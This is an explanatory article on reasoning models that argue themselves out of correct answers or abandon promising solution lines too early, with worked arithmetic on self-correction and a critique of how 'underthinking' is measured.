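# Second-guessing and premature abandonment of correct lines in reasoning models

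## What it means to lose a right answer while reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of tokens, with false starts and checks left in. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are the best-known early reasoning models.

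Reasoning at length generally makes these models more accurate, but it also gives them room to fail on problems they were on track to solve. A model can reach the right answer and then argue itself out of it, or it can start on a method that would have worked and abandon it too early. Most of the evidence on both failures comes from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) working on math problems. Researchers need the whole reasoning trace to see either failure, and questions with checkable answers to confirm it.

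Reasoning models are usually trained in two stages. Developers first have the model imitate worked examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this pairing as the dominant recipe.

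The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of the second stage in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped the worked examples altogether. For each question the model wrote 16 complete attempts. A rule-based check rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer (a number that matches the key, say, or code that passes its tests) and, with equal weight, for keeping to the required format. No part of the reward depended on the quality of the working. The algorithm then scored each attempt against its group:

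advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format, 12 are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The group mean is 0.75, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. An attempt that found the answer halfway through and then discarded it gets the same −1.7 as one that never came close. This is one reason to ask whether training encourages the two failures.

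DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point "wait" suddenly became more frequent in them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the DeepSeek models reason, names "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that a model is reconsidering what it has written.

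### One problem, two failed traces

Suppose the question is how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. Fifty are divisible by 2 and 33 by 3. Adding 50 and 33 counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67.

In the first invented trace the model does exactly this and writes 67. Then it writes: "Wait, numbers like 6 and 12 are in both groups, so I need to take out the overlap." It subtracts 16 again and answers 51. The remark about 6 and 12 is true, which is what makes the slip easy to miss. The overlap had already gone. (51 happens to be the number of integers divisible by exactly one of 2 and 3, so the extra step answers a different question correctly.)

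The 67 in this trace is a candidate answer, meaning an answer to the whole question that appears before the final one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines a reflection as the reasoning between one candidate answer and the next. Overturning is when a reflection replaces a right candidate answer with a wrong one, and repair is when it replaces a wrong one with a right one. If the model had first written 83, noticed that it had counted 6 twice and moved to 67, the same "wait" would have introduced a repair.

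In the second invented trace, the model writes 50 + 33 but doesn't finish the calculation. Instead it writes, "Alternatively, I could just list them: 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12..." The list breaks off somewhere in the forties, and the model guesses 70 without ever writing the correct answer, 67.

A thought is a stretch of the trace that follows one approach. This trace has two, adding the groups and listing the numbers, and the word "alternatively" marks the thought switch between them. The first thought was one subtraction away from the answer. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term "underthinking" for leaving a promising thought before working it through.

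One example comes from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model. The problem involved two equations in x and y. In its first thought, which took 411 tokens, the model recognised that the equations resembled those of two ellipses and looked for points satisfying both, which was a valid start. It then wrote about 7,270 more tokens, reaching 25 thoughts in total, and ended with a guess that nothing in the trace supported.

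When a model overturns a right answer, that answer is still in the written reasoning, and anyone with the answer key can find it. To identify underthinking, a person or an automated judge has to decide whether a line the model never finished would have reached the right answer. Errors in these judgements carry over into any count of underthinking.

Real traces can be messier than the invented ones. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. One puzzle asks where a falling block will land. The model works out the landing cell and states it as its conclusion, but then submits the cell it had picked at the start, citing uncertainty about the height of the fall. This trace contains a repair followed by an overturning, and the task involves no competition mathematics.

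Terms also vary between papers. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), which studies models stored at reduced numerical precision, uses an automated judge to label a response "overthinking" if the correct answer appears anywhere in the reasoning but the final answer is wrong. This category is close to overturning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) uses "harmful overthinking" for a trace that ends in a wrong answer, although the model gives the right one when made to answer immediately after some prefix (the part of the trace from the start up to a chosen point).

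### Repetition and justified switches

Continued reasoning often doesn't harm the answer. Suppose the model reaches 67 and then checks it by counting the numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3. There are 33, and 100 − 33 = 67. The check uses more tokens but doesn't change the answer. Caldarella and colleagues call this verbose overthinking and distinguish it from the harmful kind.

Most reflection confirms the answer a model already has. Kang and colleagues examined eight open-weight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. Some of those answers were wrong, so "confirmation" here means only that the model repeated itself. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured more directly what continued reasoning does to a right answer. They found that small open-weight models do lose right answers,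 but rarely, and that the losses are concentrated in a few problems.

Switching can also be the right move. Suppose a trace starts by treating "divisible by 2 or 3" as "divisible by 6", gets 16, and then switches to counting the two groups separately. Abandoning the first line is good reasoning because it could not have led to 67, even though the trace contains the same "alternatively" as the failed one.

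A change of technique does not always count as a switch. For *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), human annotators used worked examples to judge whether traces contained a change of approach. A trace that begins with prime factoring and then turns to the Euclidean algorithm, another way of finding a greatest common divisor, counted as a change. Solving x + y = 10 and xy = 21 by using Vieta's formulas and then factoring did not, because those are steps of one method. Both methods in the first case are sound, so the label shows only that the model changed course, not whether it should have.

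Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the finding that wrong answers contain more switching. The model may have found a workable approach and abandoned it, or it may not have understood the problem and so tried one unworkable approach after another. Only the first is underthinking. Counting how often the model writes "alternatively" does not by itself distinguish the two cases, and in the second, getting the model to switch less would not improve its answer.

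### From prompted review to trained reflection

Researchers studied a simpler form of overturning before reasoning models existed. In 2023 it was a popular idea that a language model could improve its work if a user asked it to look again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises its answer with no outside feedback. They prompted each model to answer a question, review its answer and report problems, and answer again in light of the review, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

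| Model | GSM8K: first answer | After one review | After two | CommonSenseQA: first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

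Every model ended with lower accuracy than it started with, but the size of the drop varied widely. Some of the smaller drops deserve caution because every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test. GPT-4-Turbo's final loss on GSM8K, for example, amounts to three questions. Llama-2's accuracy fell far enough that the small sample is less of a concern.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues traced several of these gains to the answer key, which the experimenters had used to decide when to stop. A model that was already right never reviewed its work, so review could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. With this setup, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it did change, it more often spoiled a right answer than fixed a wrong one.

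Two of their GPT-3.5 transcripts show how similar a model's review looks when it corrects a wrong answer and when it rejects a right one. One problem asks what a party host will spend on $2 gift bags for 16 invited guests if a quarter will not come. The model first subtracted the absent quarter twice and answered $18, then found the mistake on review and corrected the answer to $24. The other problem asks what a man who eats two yogurts a day spends in 30 days if four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly answered $75, but on review it said it had made a mistake.

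Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suspected the review prompt, since telling a model to find problems can lead it to abandon a good answer. More neutral wording softened the effect. GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.5% on GSM8K before any review, and between 88.0% and 91.0% after one round with three different review prompts.

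The paper drew a reply the following year, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024). More consequentially, developers began to train models to self-correct instead of prompting them to do so. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which applies reinforcement learning across two successive attempts at a problem. Plain fine-tuning had tended to teach models to leave their first answer alone. SCoRe added a second training stage and adjusted the reward to prevent this, and its developers described it as one of the first methods to get clearly positive results without outside feedback.

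Reflection appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any reward aimed at it. Huang and colleagues had to ask models to review their answers, but R1-Zero reviews its reasoning inside the trace, before it gives a final answer. It has also had many thousands of scored attempts in which to learn when a second look helps.

Newer models also do better on the old two-pass test, in which a model answers a question and is then prompted to review its answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on five recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and versions of Gemini Pro. Pooled across models, review improved results on every benchmark. The largest gains came on SAT puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but quick to check. Review removed about two-thirds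 of the models' errors on them on average, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the questions.

That result bears on a question from Huang and colleagues, who had asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer the first time. A second pass can help when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

Elsewhere, accuracy rises overall even though the model abandons many right answers. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after it reviewed its answers. It corrected wrong answers on 11.0% of the questions and abandoned right ones on 8.5%, so it was right both times on only 2.5%. Many of its original right answers were probably lucky guesses, and swapping one guess for another is different from abandoning a sound derivation.

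The work by Stav and colleagues does not show that training in reflection accounts for the whole improvement since 2023. They chose tasks on which they expected revision to help, and they did not compare models with and without such training. Their strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained little from a second pass outside the SAT puzzles. They suggest that it may already correct itself while reasoning, or may simply have had fewer errors left to fix.

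## The arithmetic of checking again and of switching lines

When a model already gets most questions right, checking again puts many correct answers at risk to fix a few errors. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly this makes rechecking lower accuracy on average.

### A two-state model of checking

Suppose a model has answered a share A of a set of questions correctly, and then checks every answer once. Checking overturns a share h of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is

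A′ = A(1 − h) + (1 − A)r

If the model starts at 80% accuracy, with h at 5% and r at 10%, it gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong before checking. Checking makes 40 of the right answers wrong and corrects 20 of the wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 78%. The model corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it loses right ones, but it has four times as many right answers to lose.

A second round starts from 780 right and 220 wrong, loses 39, gains 22 and leaves 76.3%. The losses shrink each time because fewer right answers remain. Accuracy stops moving when the two flows are equal, that is when Ah = (1 − A)r, which gives

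A = r / (r + h)

In this case the limit is 10/15, or 66.7%. The starting accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that began at 30% with the same two rates would approach the same limit.

A round of checking therefore raises accuracy only if r/h, the ratio of the repair rate to the overturn rate, exceeds A/(1 − A), where A is the accuracy before checking. At 80% accuracy the ratio must be above 4, so a model that repairs 10% of its wrong answers must overturn fewer than 2.5% of its right ones. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the required ratio as 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, if checking overturns more than 1 in 19 right answers, accuracy falls even if the model repairs every wrong one.

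In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 pairings of a model with a test. Three pairings illustrate the break-even rule. BoolQ, one of the tests, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers repaired | Ratio needed | Actual ratio | Change in accuracy |
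|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 0.2 | 1.8 | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 8.4 | 6.4 | −1.1 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | 12.3 | 10.7 | −0.3 points |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one was much better at keeping its right answers, but its accuracy still fell because it had many more of them to lose. The smaller model's 17.4% score is suspiciously low, given that the older Llama-2 scored 62% on GSM8K in tests by Huang and colleagues, and some of its gain may come from a setup that handicapped its first answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the only reasoning model of the three. Its loss was four answers out of 1,319, which could easily be chance, and about half its traces hit a 1,024-token limit before they finished.

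### Do the two rates stay the same?

For a single round, the formula holds by definition for any set of before-and-after answers, as Reitich notes. It becomes a theory only when someone assumes that h and r will be the same in the next round or on other questions.

Several groups have published results based on that assumption. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same two-state model and reach the same break-even rule. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the repeated version directly. They estimated the two rates from one round of revision, plotted the accuracy curve the formula predicts, and compared it with five real rounds. They report that the predicted curves lay close to the measured ones for eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight datasets. They also set Llama3-8B's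 starting accuracy at levels from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same final value each time.

The design favoured this outcome. In each round the model received only its latest answer, with nothing to show whether this was the first check or the fifth. A reasoning model's input includes everything it has written so far. None of the eight models was a reasoning model, and Yang and colleagues say their theory does not yet cover long chains of reasoning.

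*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-state model to three reasoning models: QwQ-32B and two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The models rethought their answers over many rounds on five mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which started with the lowest accuracy, rose from 71.1% to 90.5% on GSM8K with up to eight rounds. QwQ-32B started at 94.8% on the same test and was back at 94.8% with up to 64 rounds. The break-even rule predicts this pattern.

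The numerical fit is less impressive than it first looks. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, predicted and measured final accuracy differed by 2.88 points on average. The error was 0.1 points or less on three of the five benchmarks, so it must have averaged about 7 points on the other two. The paper also describes calculating the predicted accuracy from transitions observed on the benchmark itself. If the rates come from the same runs, some agreement is automatic, because over many rounds the number of correct answers lost must roughly balance the number of wrong answers repaired. Rates estimated for individual questions were too unstable to use, so the experimenters averaged them over each benchmark.

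Average switching rates can mislead because questions differ. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the first round lost 40 right answers and repaired 20 wrong ones. Suppose that the model never changes 700 of its right answers and never fixes 150 of its wrong ones, because those questions are too hard for it. The other 150 questions are unstable: in each round, the model has a 40% chance of switching each answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 100 of these start out right, the first round loses 40 and repairs 20, as before, and accuracy falls to 78%. But over further rounds the unstable questions settle at half right, so accuracy never goes below 77.5%. The constant-rate formula, fitted to the same first round, predicts an eventual accuracy of 66.7%.

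The evidence leans towards something like this second picture, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that losses are concentrated in a few problems. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) covers up to five passes of revision and finds that the information gained from each extra pass drops to near zero after the first. If the rates were constant, the change in accuracy would shrink gradually, with each round's change a fixed proportion of the previous one (85% in the worked case). The comparison is loose, though, because information gain and accuracy are different measures.

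These rates also depend on which questions a model faces. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems after seeing another model's worked solution, and measured how often this corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. When the test contained only problems of one nesting level, rates averaged over all the problems predicted accuracy with an average error of 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level cut the error to 3.8 points. Applying h and r from one benchmark to a harder one is likely to produce errors of the same kind.

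### A toy case of switching

We can use a similar calculation, with a budget of tokens in place of rounds, to estimate how much leaving lines too early lowers a model's chance of success. Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens, every line takes 600 to finish, and 30% of lines lead to the answer. Suppose also that the model always recognises a right line once it has finished it. If it finishes n lines, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

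| Tokens spent on each line | Lines started | Lines finished | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 600 | 10 | 10 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 6 | 88% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 3 | 66% |
| 6,000 | 1 | 1 | 30% |

Abandoning a line too early is much worse than abandoning it too late. A model that gives up at 590 tokens finishes no lines, just like one that gives up at 300. A model that stays until 610 finishes nine lines instead of ten and still succeeds 96% of the time. On these assumptions, a model that doesn't know how long a line will take should err on the side of staying.

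The cliff comes partly from the assumption that every line has the same length. If half of the lines need 600 tokens and half need 1,200, a model that leaves at 600 succeeds 80% of the time and one that leaves at 1,200 succeeds 83%, so the choice between them makes little difference. A model that drops a real line also keeps something from it, such as a useful intermediate result, and can return to the line later.

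A more serious objection is that 30% may be an average over very different problems. Suppose 60% of lines work on half of the problems and no line works on the rest. Leaving each line at 600 tokens then succeeds 50% of the time, and staying for 2,000 succeeds 47%. Almost all of the benefit from trying more lines disappears because the model has either a good chance on each line or no chance. This arithmetic underlies the alternative explanation that Wang and colleagues gave in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, that a model may switch often because it hasn't understood the problem.

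The toy model also assumes that the reasoning model always judges finished lines correctly. If the reasoning model instead accepts 10% of finished wrong lines as right, the success rate for leaving at 600 tokens drops from 97% to 80%, while the rate for staying 2,000 tokens drops only from 66% to 61%. The drop is larger for leaving early because it involves trying more lines, which gives more chances to accept a wrong one.

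Models also second-guess correct work. In the experiments in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), models continued partial traces, some of which contained a planted error. After reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 73.7% of the traces with an error, up from 47.1% before training, and 25.4% of the error-free traces, up from 19.9%. Training made the word a better signal of an error but also made false alarms more common. If one partial trace in ten contained an error, about three-quarters of the "waits" would come after correct work. Most of those checks would presumably just confirm the work, but any of them could lead the model to abandon a correct line.

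### Why accuracy can fall as reasoning gets longer

Both calculations take the model's error rates as given. Other researchers have tried to explain why longer reasoning would produce more errors.

Studies repeatedly find that accuracy tends to rise with the length of the trace, peak and then fall. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* shows this for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a best amount of reasoning across a range of models and ten logic and tracking tasks. Models write longer traces on harder problems, which could explain the fall by itself, so comparing several attempts at the same question gives better evidence. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the longest of several attempts was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate on average than a randomly chosen one. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*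 (2025) ranks ten attempts per question by length and finds that accuracy peaks among the shorter ones, though not always at the shortest.

Even these comparisons don't show that length causes the errors. An attempt that starts badly may run long because the model is still trying to recover.

One explanation is that errors accumulate step by step. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More Is Less*, argue that accuracy typically rises and then falls as the number of steps grows. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but every step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of failing a problem in one step, that using more steps divides this risk evenly between them, and that every step adds a 1% risk of a mistake. The model would then succeed 19% of the time with one step, 40% with six, 33% with thirty and 16% with a hundred.

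This is close to the two-state model with r set to zero. Slips are never repaired, so accuracy falls towards zero instead of settling at r/(r + h). That is a strong assumption for reasoning models, which sometimes catch their own mistakes.

*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) explains the best length differently, as a balance between chains too short to fit the task and chains so long that what the model learned in training fails to carry over to new problems. In its experiments, the best length grew with problem difficulty and shrank for more capable models. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts a best length, but objects that Wu and colleagues rely on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty.

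Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, locate the problem in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text when it produces the next token. They studied tasks in which a model has to keep exact track of a changing state, such as rearranging a list into a target order by swapping neighbours. In principle attention has far more capacity than such a puzzle needs. Their proposal is that, as the chain grows, attention spreads over more text and the model retrieves the current state less reliably at each step. The error rate per step therefore rises:

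error at step d = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the initial error rate, and γ/L sets how fast it grows. For GPT-4o, the fitted error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step.

The two explanations differ on what happens late in a chain. If errors depend only on how hard each step is, a step of the same difficulty should fail as often at position 30 as at position 3. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten swaps. At a constant error rate, it would solve about 47% of those that needed thirty, but it solved 34%, and a statistical test rejected the constant rate. The "horizon", the number of steps at which accuracy drops below 50%, was between 19 and 31 for all twelve models tested, including the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

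This isn't conclusive, because Guo and colleagues used the number of swaps a puzzle needs as a stand-in for position in the chain. A thirty-swap puzzle probably also involves harder choices at each step, which would raise the error rate without any decline in attention. Their direct evidence on attention is also modest, since they estimate that the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the model requires.

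The explanations also differ on whether training can help. If models fail mostly because their chains are the wrong length, training them on chains of the right length should recover a good deal of accuracy. Guo and colleagues predicted a gain of under 3 points if attention is the limit, and at least 5 otherwise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the ideal length, and it gained 0.9 points. Prompting models to reason for longer added about a point at most. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, using an exact solver raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%.

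Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they extrapolated the 5-point threshold, and they ran the training experiment on one small model. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, report substantial improvements from training on chains of the right length. The tasks differ, and Guo and colleagues restrict their claim to exact state-tracking, where a single error makes the answer wrong. They expect extended reasoning to keep helping on short word problems like those in GSM8K, and they think both mechanisms probably operate. A cleaner test would place identical steps early and late in a chain and compare how often the model gets them wrong.

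## Counting abandoned lines in written reasoning

The toy model of switching shows how harmful leaving a good line too early can be, but not how often real models do it. Wang and colleagues tried to measure that frequency in January 2025, in the paper that introduced the term "underthinking".

They studied QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and an earlier preview of R1 on three tests. MATH500 has 500 school competition problems graded from level 1 to 5. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so they added 60 from the two previous years for some analyses. They did not test the R1 preview on GPQA because its website allowed only 50 messages a day.

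To split traces into thoughts, the researchers read QwQ-32B-Preview's responses by hand and collected expressions that signal a change of direction. They then had Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional language model, find every such expression in a response and classify it as a real change of approach or a habit of style. Only the real changes counted as thought switches. This works better than counting uses of "alternatively", but it still misses any switch a model makes without a stock phrase. It may also miss more switches in DeepSeek-R1's responses, because the phrases came from QwQ-32B-Preview's.

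### More switching in wrong responses

On AIME 2024, the models' wrong responses had on average 225% more tokens and 418% more thought switches than their right ones, so the thoughts in wrong responses were shorter by roughly a third. Wrong responses also had more thought switches on the other tests. Two conventional models, Qwen-Math-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong responses.

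Wang and colleagues attribute the extra tokens to the extra switching and suggest that switching hurts accuracy. But harder problems cause both errors and switching. In their MATH500 results, every model writes more thoughts as difficulty rises.

Difficulty alone can produce a large gap in the number of thoughts between wrong and right responses. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. A model writes 2 thoughts on every easy problem and gets 90% right, and it writes 12 on every hard problem and gets 20% right. Wrong responses then average 10.9 thoughts and right ones 3.8, a gap of 185%. Switching has no effect on accuracy in this example, since every attempt at a given problem has the same number of thoughts.

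The accuracies that Wang and colleagues first report for AIME 2024 correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30 (14 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 22 for DeepSeek-R1), which suggests one response per problem. If so, each model's right and wrong responses came from different problems.

### Right and wrong attempts at the same problem

Wang and colleagues compared the lengths of different attempts at the same problem, which removes the effect of difficulty, but they did not compare switches. They sampled 32 responses to each AIME 2024 problem, repeatedly drew a few at random, and picked the shortest, a rule Raoof and Dimakis had proposed as "laconic decoding". Shorter attempts were again more often right. Picking the shortest of four raised accuracy from 38.4% to 47.0% for QwQ-32B-Preview and from 73.9% to 81.4% for DeepSeek-R1. With sixteen responses, DeepSeek-R1 reached 83.2%, but QwQ-32B-Preview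 fell to 45.1%.

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* reports a similar pattern after sorting questions into thirds by how often the model solved them. Within each third, correct attempts were typically shorter than wrong ones, even though the models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on harder questions.

Longer traces also contain more signs of hesitation, whether or not their answers are right. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) compares pairs of correct solutions to the same problem and counts words such as "alternatively", "wait" and "maybe". In every model, the longer solution tended to have more of these words per 100 words. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) also found more self-revision in longer solutions. A trace that often uses "alternatively" may therefore simply be a long one that reached the right answer.

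These results link wrong answers to length, and length to hesitation. A more direct test would count switches in right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Even that wouldn't show whether the model switched before or after it went wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the trouble comes before the switching. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests eight models on abductive reasoning, or inferring the best explanation for a set of observations. Wrong traces had more backtracking and branching than right ones around the midpoint, but they had more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, before the model had settled on any hypothesis. This fits the idea that models switch because they are already confused. The comparison is within datasets, though, not within questions, so harder questions could account for some of both patterns.

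### Judging whether a thought could have worked

Wang and colleagues asked whether each abandoned thought could have led to the right answer, to distinguish underthinking from a failure to understand the problem.

Two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, judged whether each thought was correct. Each judge received the problem, a single thought and the correct answer. Its instructions were to check the thought, carry the line through to the end if it could produce the correct answer, and rate its confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if either judge gave a 2. This means that a judge rated the line as one it could finish, so a "correct" thought need not contain an answer.

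Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that passed. In more than half of them, over 10% of the thoughts passed. Early thoughts passed more often than later ones, and more capable models had fewer passing thoughts in their wrong responses. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models often start on a workable approach but don't stay with it.

This test is weakened by the fact that the judges could see the answer. A capable reasoning model given the answer may fill in the missing steps itself, and many opening thoughts do little more than restate the problem and propose a sensible first move. In QwQ-32B-Preview's attempt at the ellipse problem, described earlier, the first thought was a valid start, but most of the work remained, and it is hard to tell whether the model could have finished it.

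Wang and colleagues tested the judges on the final thought from each of QwQ-32B-Preview's 90 responses to AIME problems, using the correctness of the response as the true label. They shortened the 35 right thoughts to match the average length of the 55 wrong ones, about 278 tokens. The judges passed 82.9% of the right thoughts and rejected 81.8% of the wrong ones, which means they passed 10 wrong thoughts.

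That error rate matters when a response contains many thoughts. If the errors were independent, ten wrong thoughts would yield at least one false pass 87% of the time, and six would do so 70% of the time. Ten wrong thoughts would yield two or more false passes, which is over 10% of the thoughts, 57% of the time. Both figures are close to what Wang and colleagues found, so their results could have come from responses with no promising thoughts.

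The 87% is uncertain because the check covered only 55 wrong thoughts. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%, which would put the 87% between 65% and 97%. The errors are also probably not independent. If some problems are easy to finish once the answer is known, false passes will cluster in the responses to those problems, and fewer responses will contain one. Final thoughts may also be easier to judge than early ones, because they often state an answer that the judge can compare with the key.

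The drop in pass rates from early to late thoughts is evidence that the judges weren't just passing wrong thoughts at random, because random passes wouldn't depend on a thought's position. But the drop may not reflect underthinking. An early thought commits the model to less, so it has had fewer chances to go wrong. Late thoughts also occur only in responses with many thoughts, which tend to be responses to the hardest problems. Both effects would produce the same decline even if the model never dropped a line it could have finished.

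### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues turned these judgements into a single number. For each wrong response, they take the tokens from the start up to the end of the first correct thought, and divide by the total number of tokens in the response. The underthinking score is the average over all wrong responses of

1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens)

In the ellipse example, the first correct thought ended at token 411 of 7,681, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. A wrong response with no correct thought gets 0, on the grounds that the model never understood the problem. The average includes only wrong responses.

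The score depends heavily on how long the model continues after the first correct thought. If QwQ-32B-Preview had stopped 400 tokens after that thought, the same abandoned line would have scored 0.49.

DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ-32B-Preview on all three tests. Its underthinking score was worse on MATH500 and GPQA but better on AIME 2024. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview: accuracy | Score | Score from 32 samples | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | Score | Score from 32 samples |
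|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, level 5 | 84.3% | 58.2 | 69 | 92.5% | 65.4 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 48.3 | 59 | 73.2% | 58.8 | – |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 65.0 | 66 | 73.3% | 37.0 | 56 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may reason at length without converging when it is unsure on MATH500 and GPQA, and that it may be better suited to AIME problems. Chance is a simpler explanation, since DeepSeek-R1 got only 8 of the 30 AIME problems wrong and its score of 37.0 is an average over those 8 responses.

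Later results from 32 samples per problem make it more likely that the apparent reversal between tests is due to chance. For these experiments, Wang and colleagues reported a weighted score that counts every right response as 0. Dividing it by the share of wrong responses recovers the original kind of score. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's weighted score was 14.6 and 26.2% of its responses were wrong, which gives 56. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview on that test shrinks from 28 points to 10. On the other two tests, QwQ-32B-Preview's scores rise to about the level of DeepSeek-R1's earlier scores, or slightly above. There are no 32-sample figures for DeepSeek-R1 on those tests, and the two sets of runs may have used different settings, so this doesn't establish which model underthinks more.

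False passes also raise the score, especially in responses with more thoughts. Suppose a wrong response consists of equally long thoughts, none of which could have worked, and the judges pass each one independently with a probability of 18%.

| Thoughts in the response | Chance of at least one false pass | Expected underthinking score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 30 |
| 10 | 87% | 52 |
| 20 | 98% | 73 |

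Most of the published scores fall within this range, even though the imaginary model's responses contain no good lines to abandon. Real responses probably contain some thoughts that should pass, so the published scores aren't necessarily all noise. But a difference between two models' scores could come only from how many thoughts each one writes.

### Counting short thoughts

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, measured underthinking without judging the thoughts at all. They split a trace into thoughts with a capable language model such as DeepSeek-V3, then counted the thoughts shorter than a chosen number of tokens. They call this count the underthinking frequency:

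underthinking frequency = number of thoughts with fewer than L tokens

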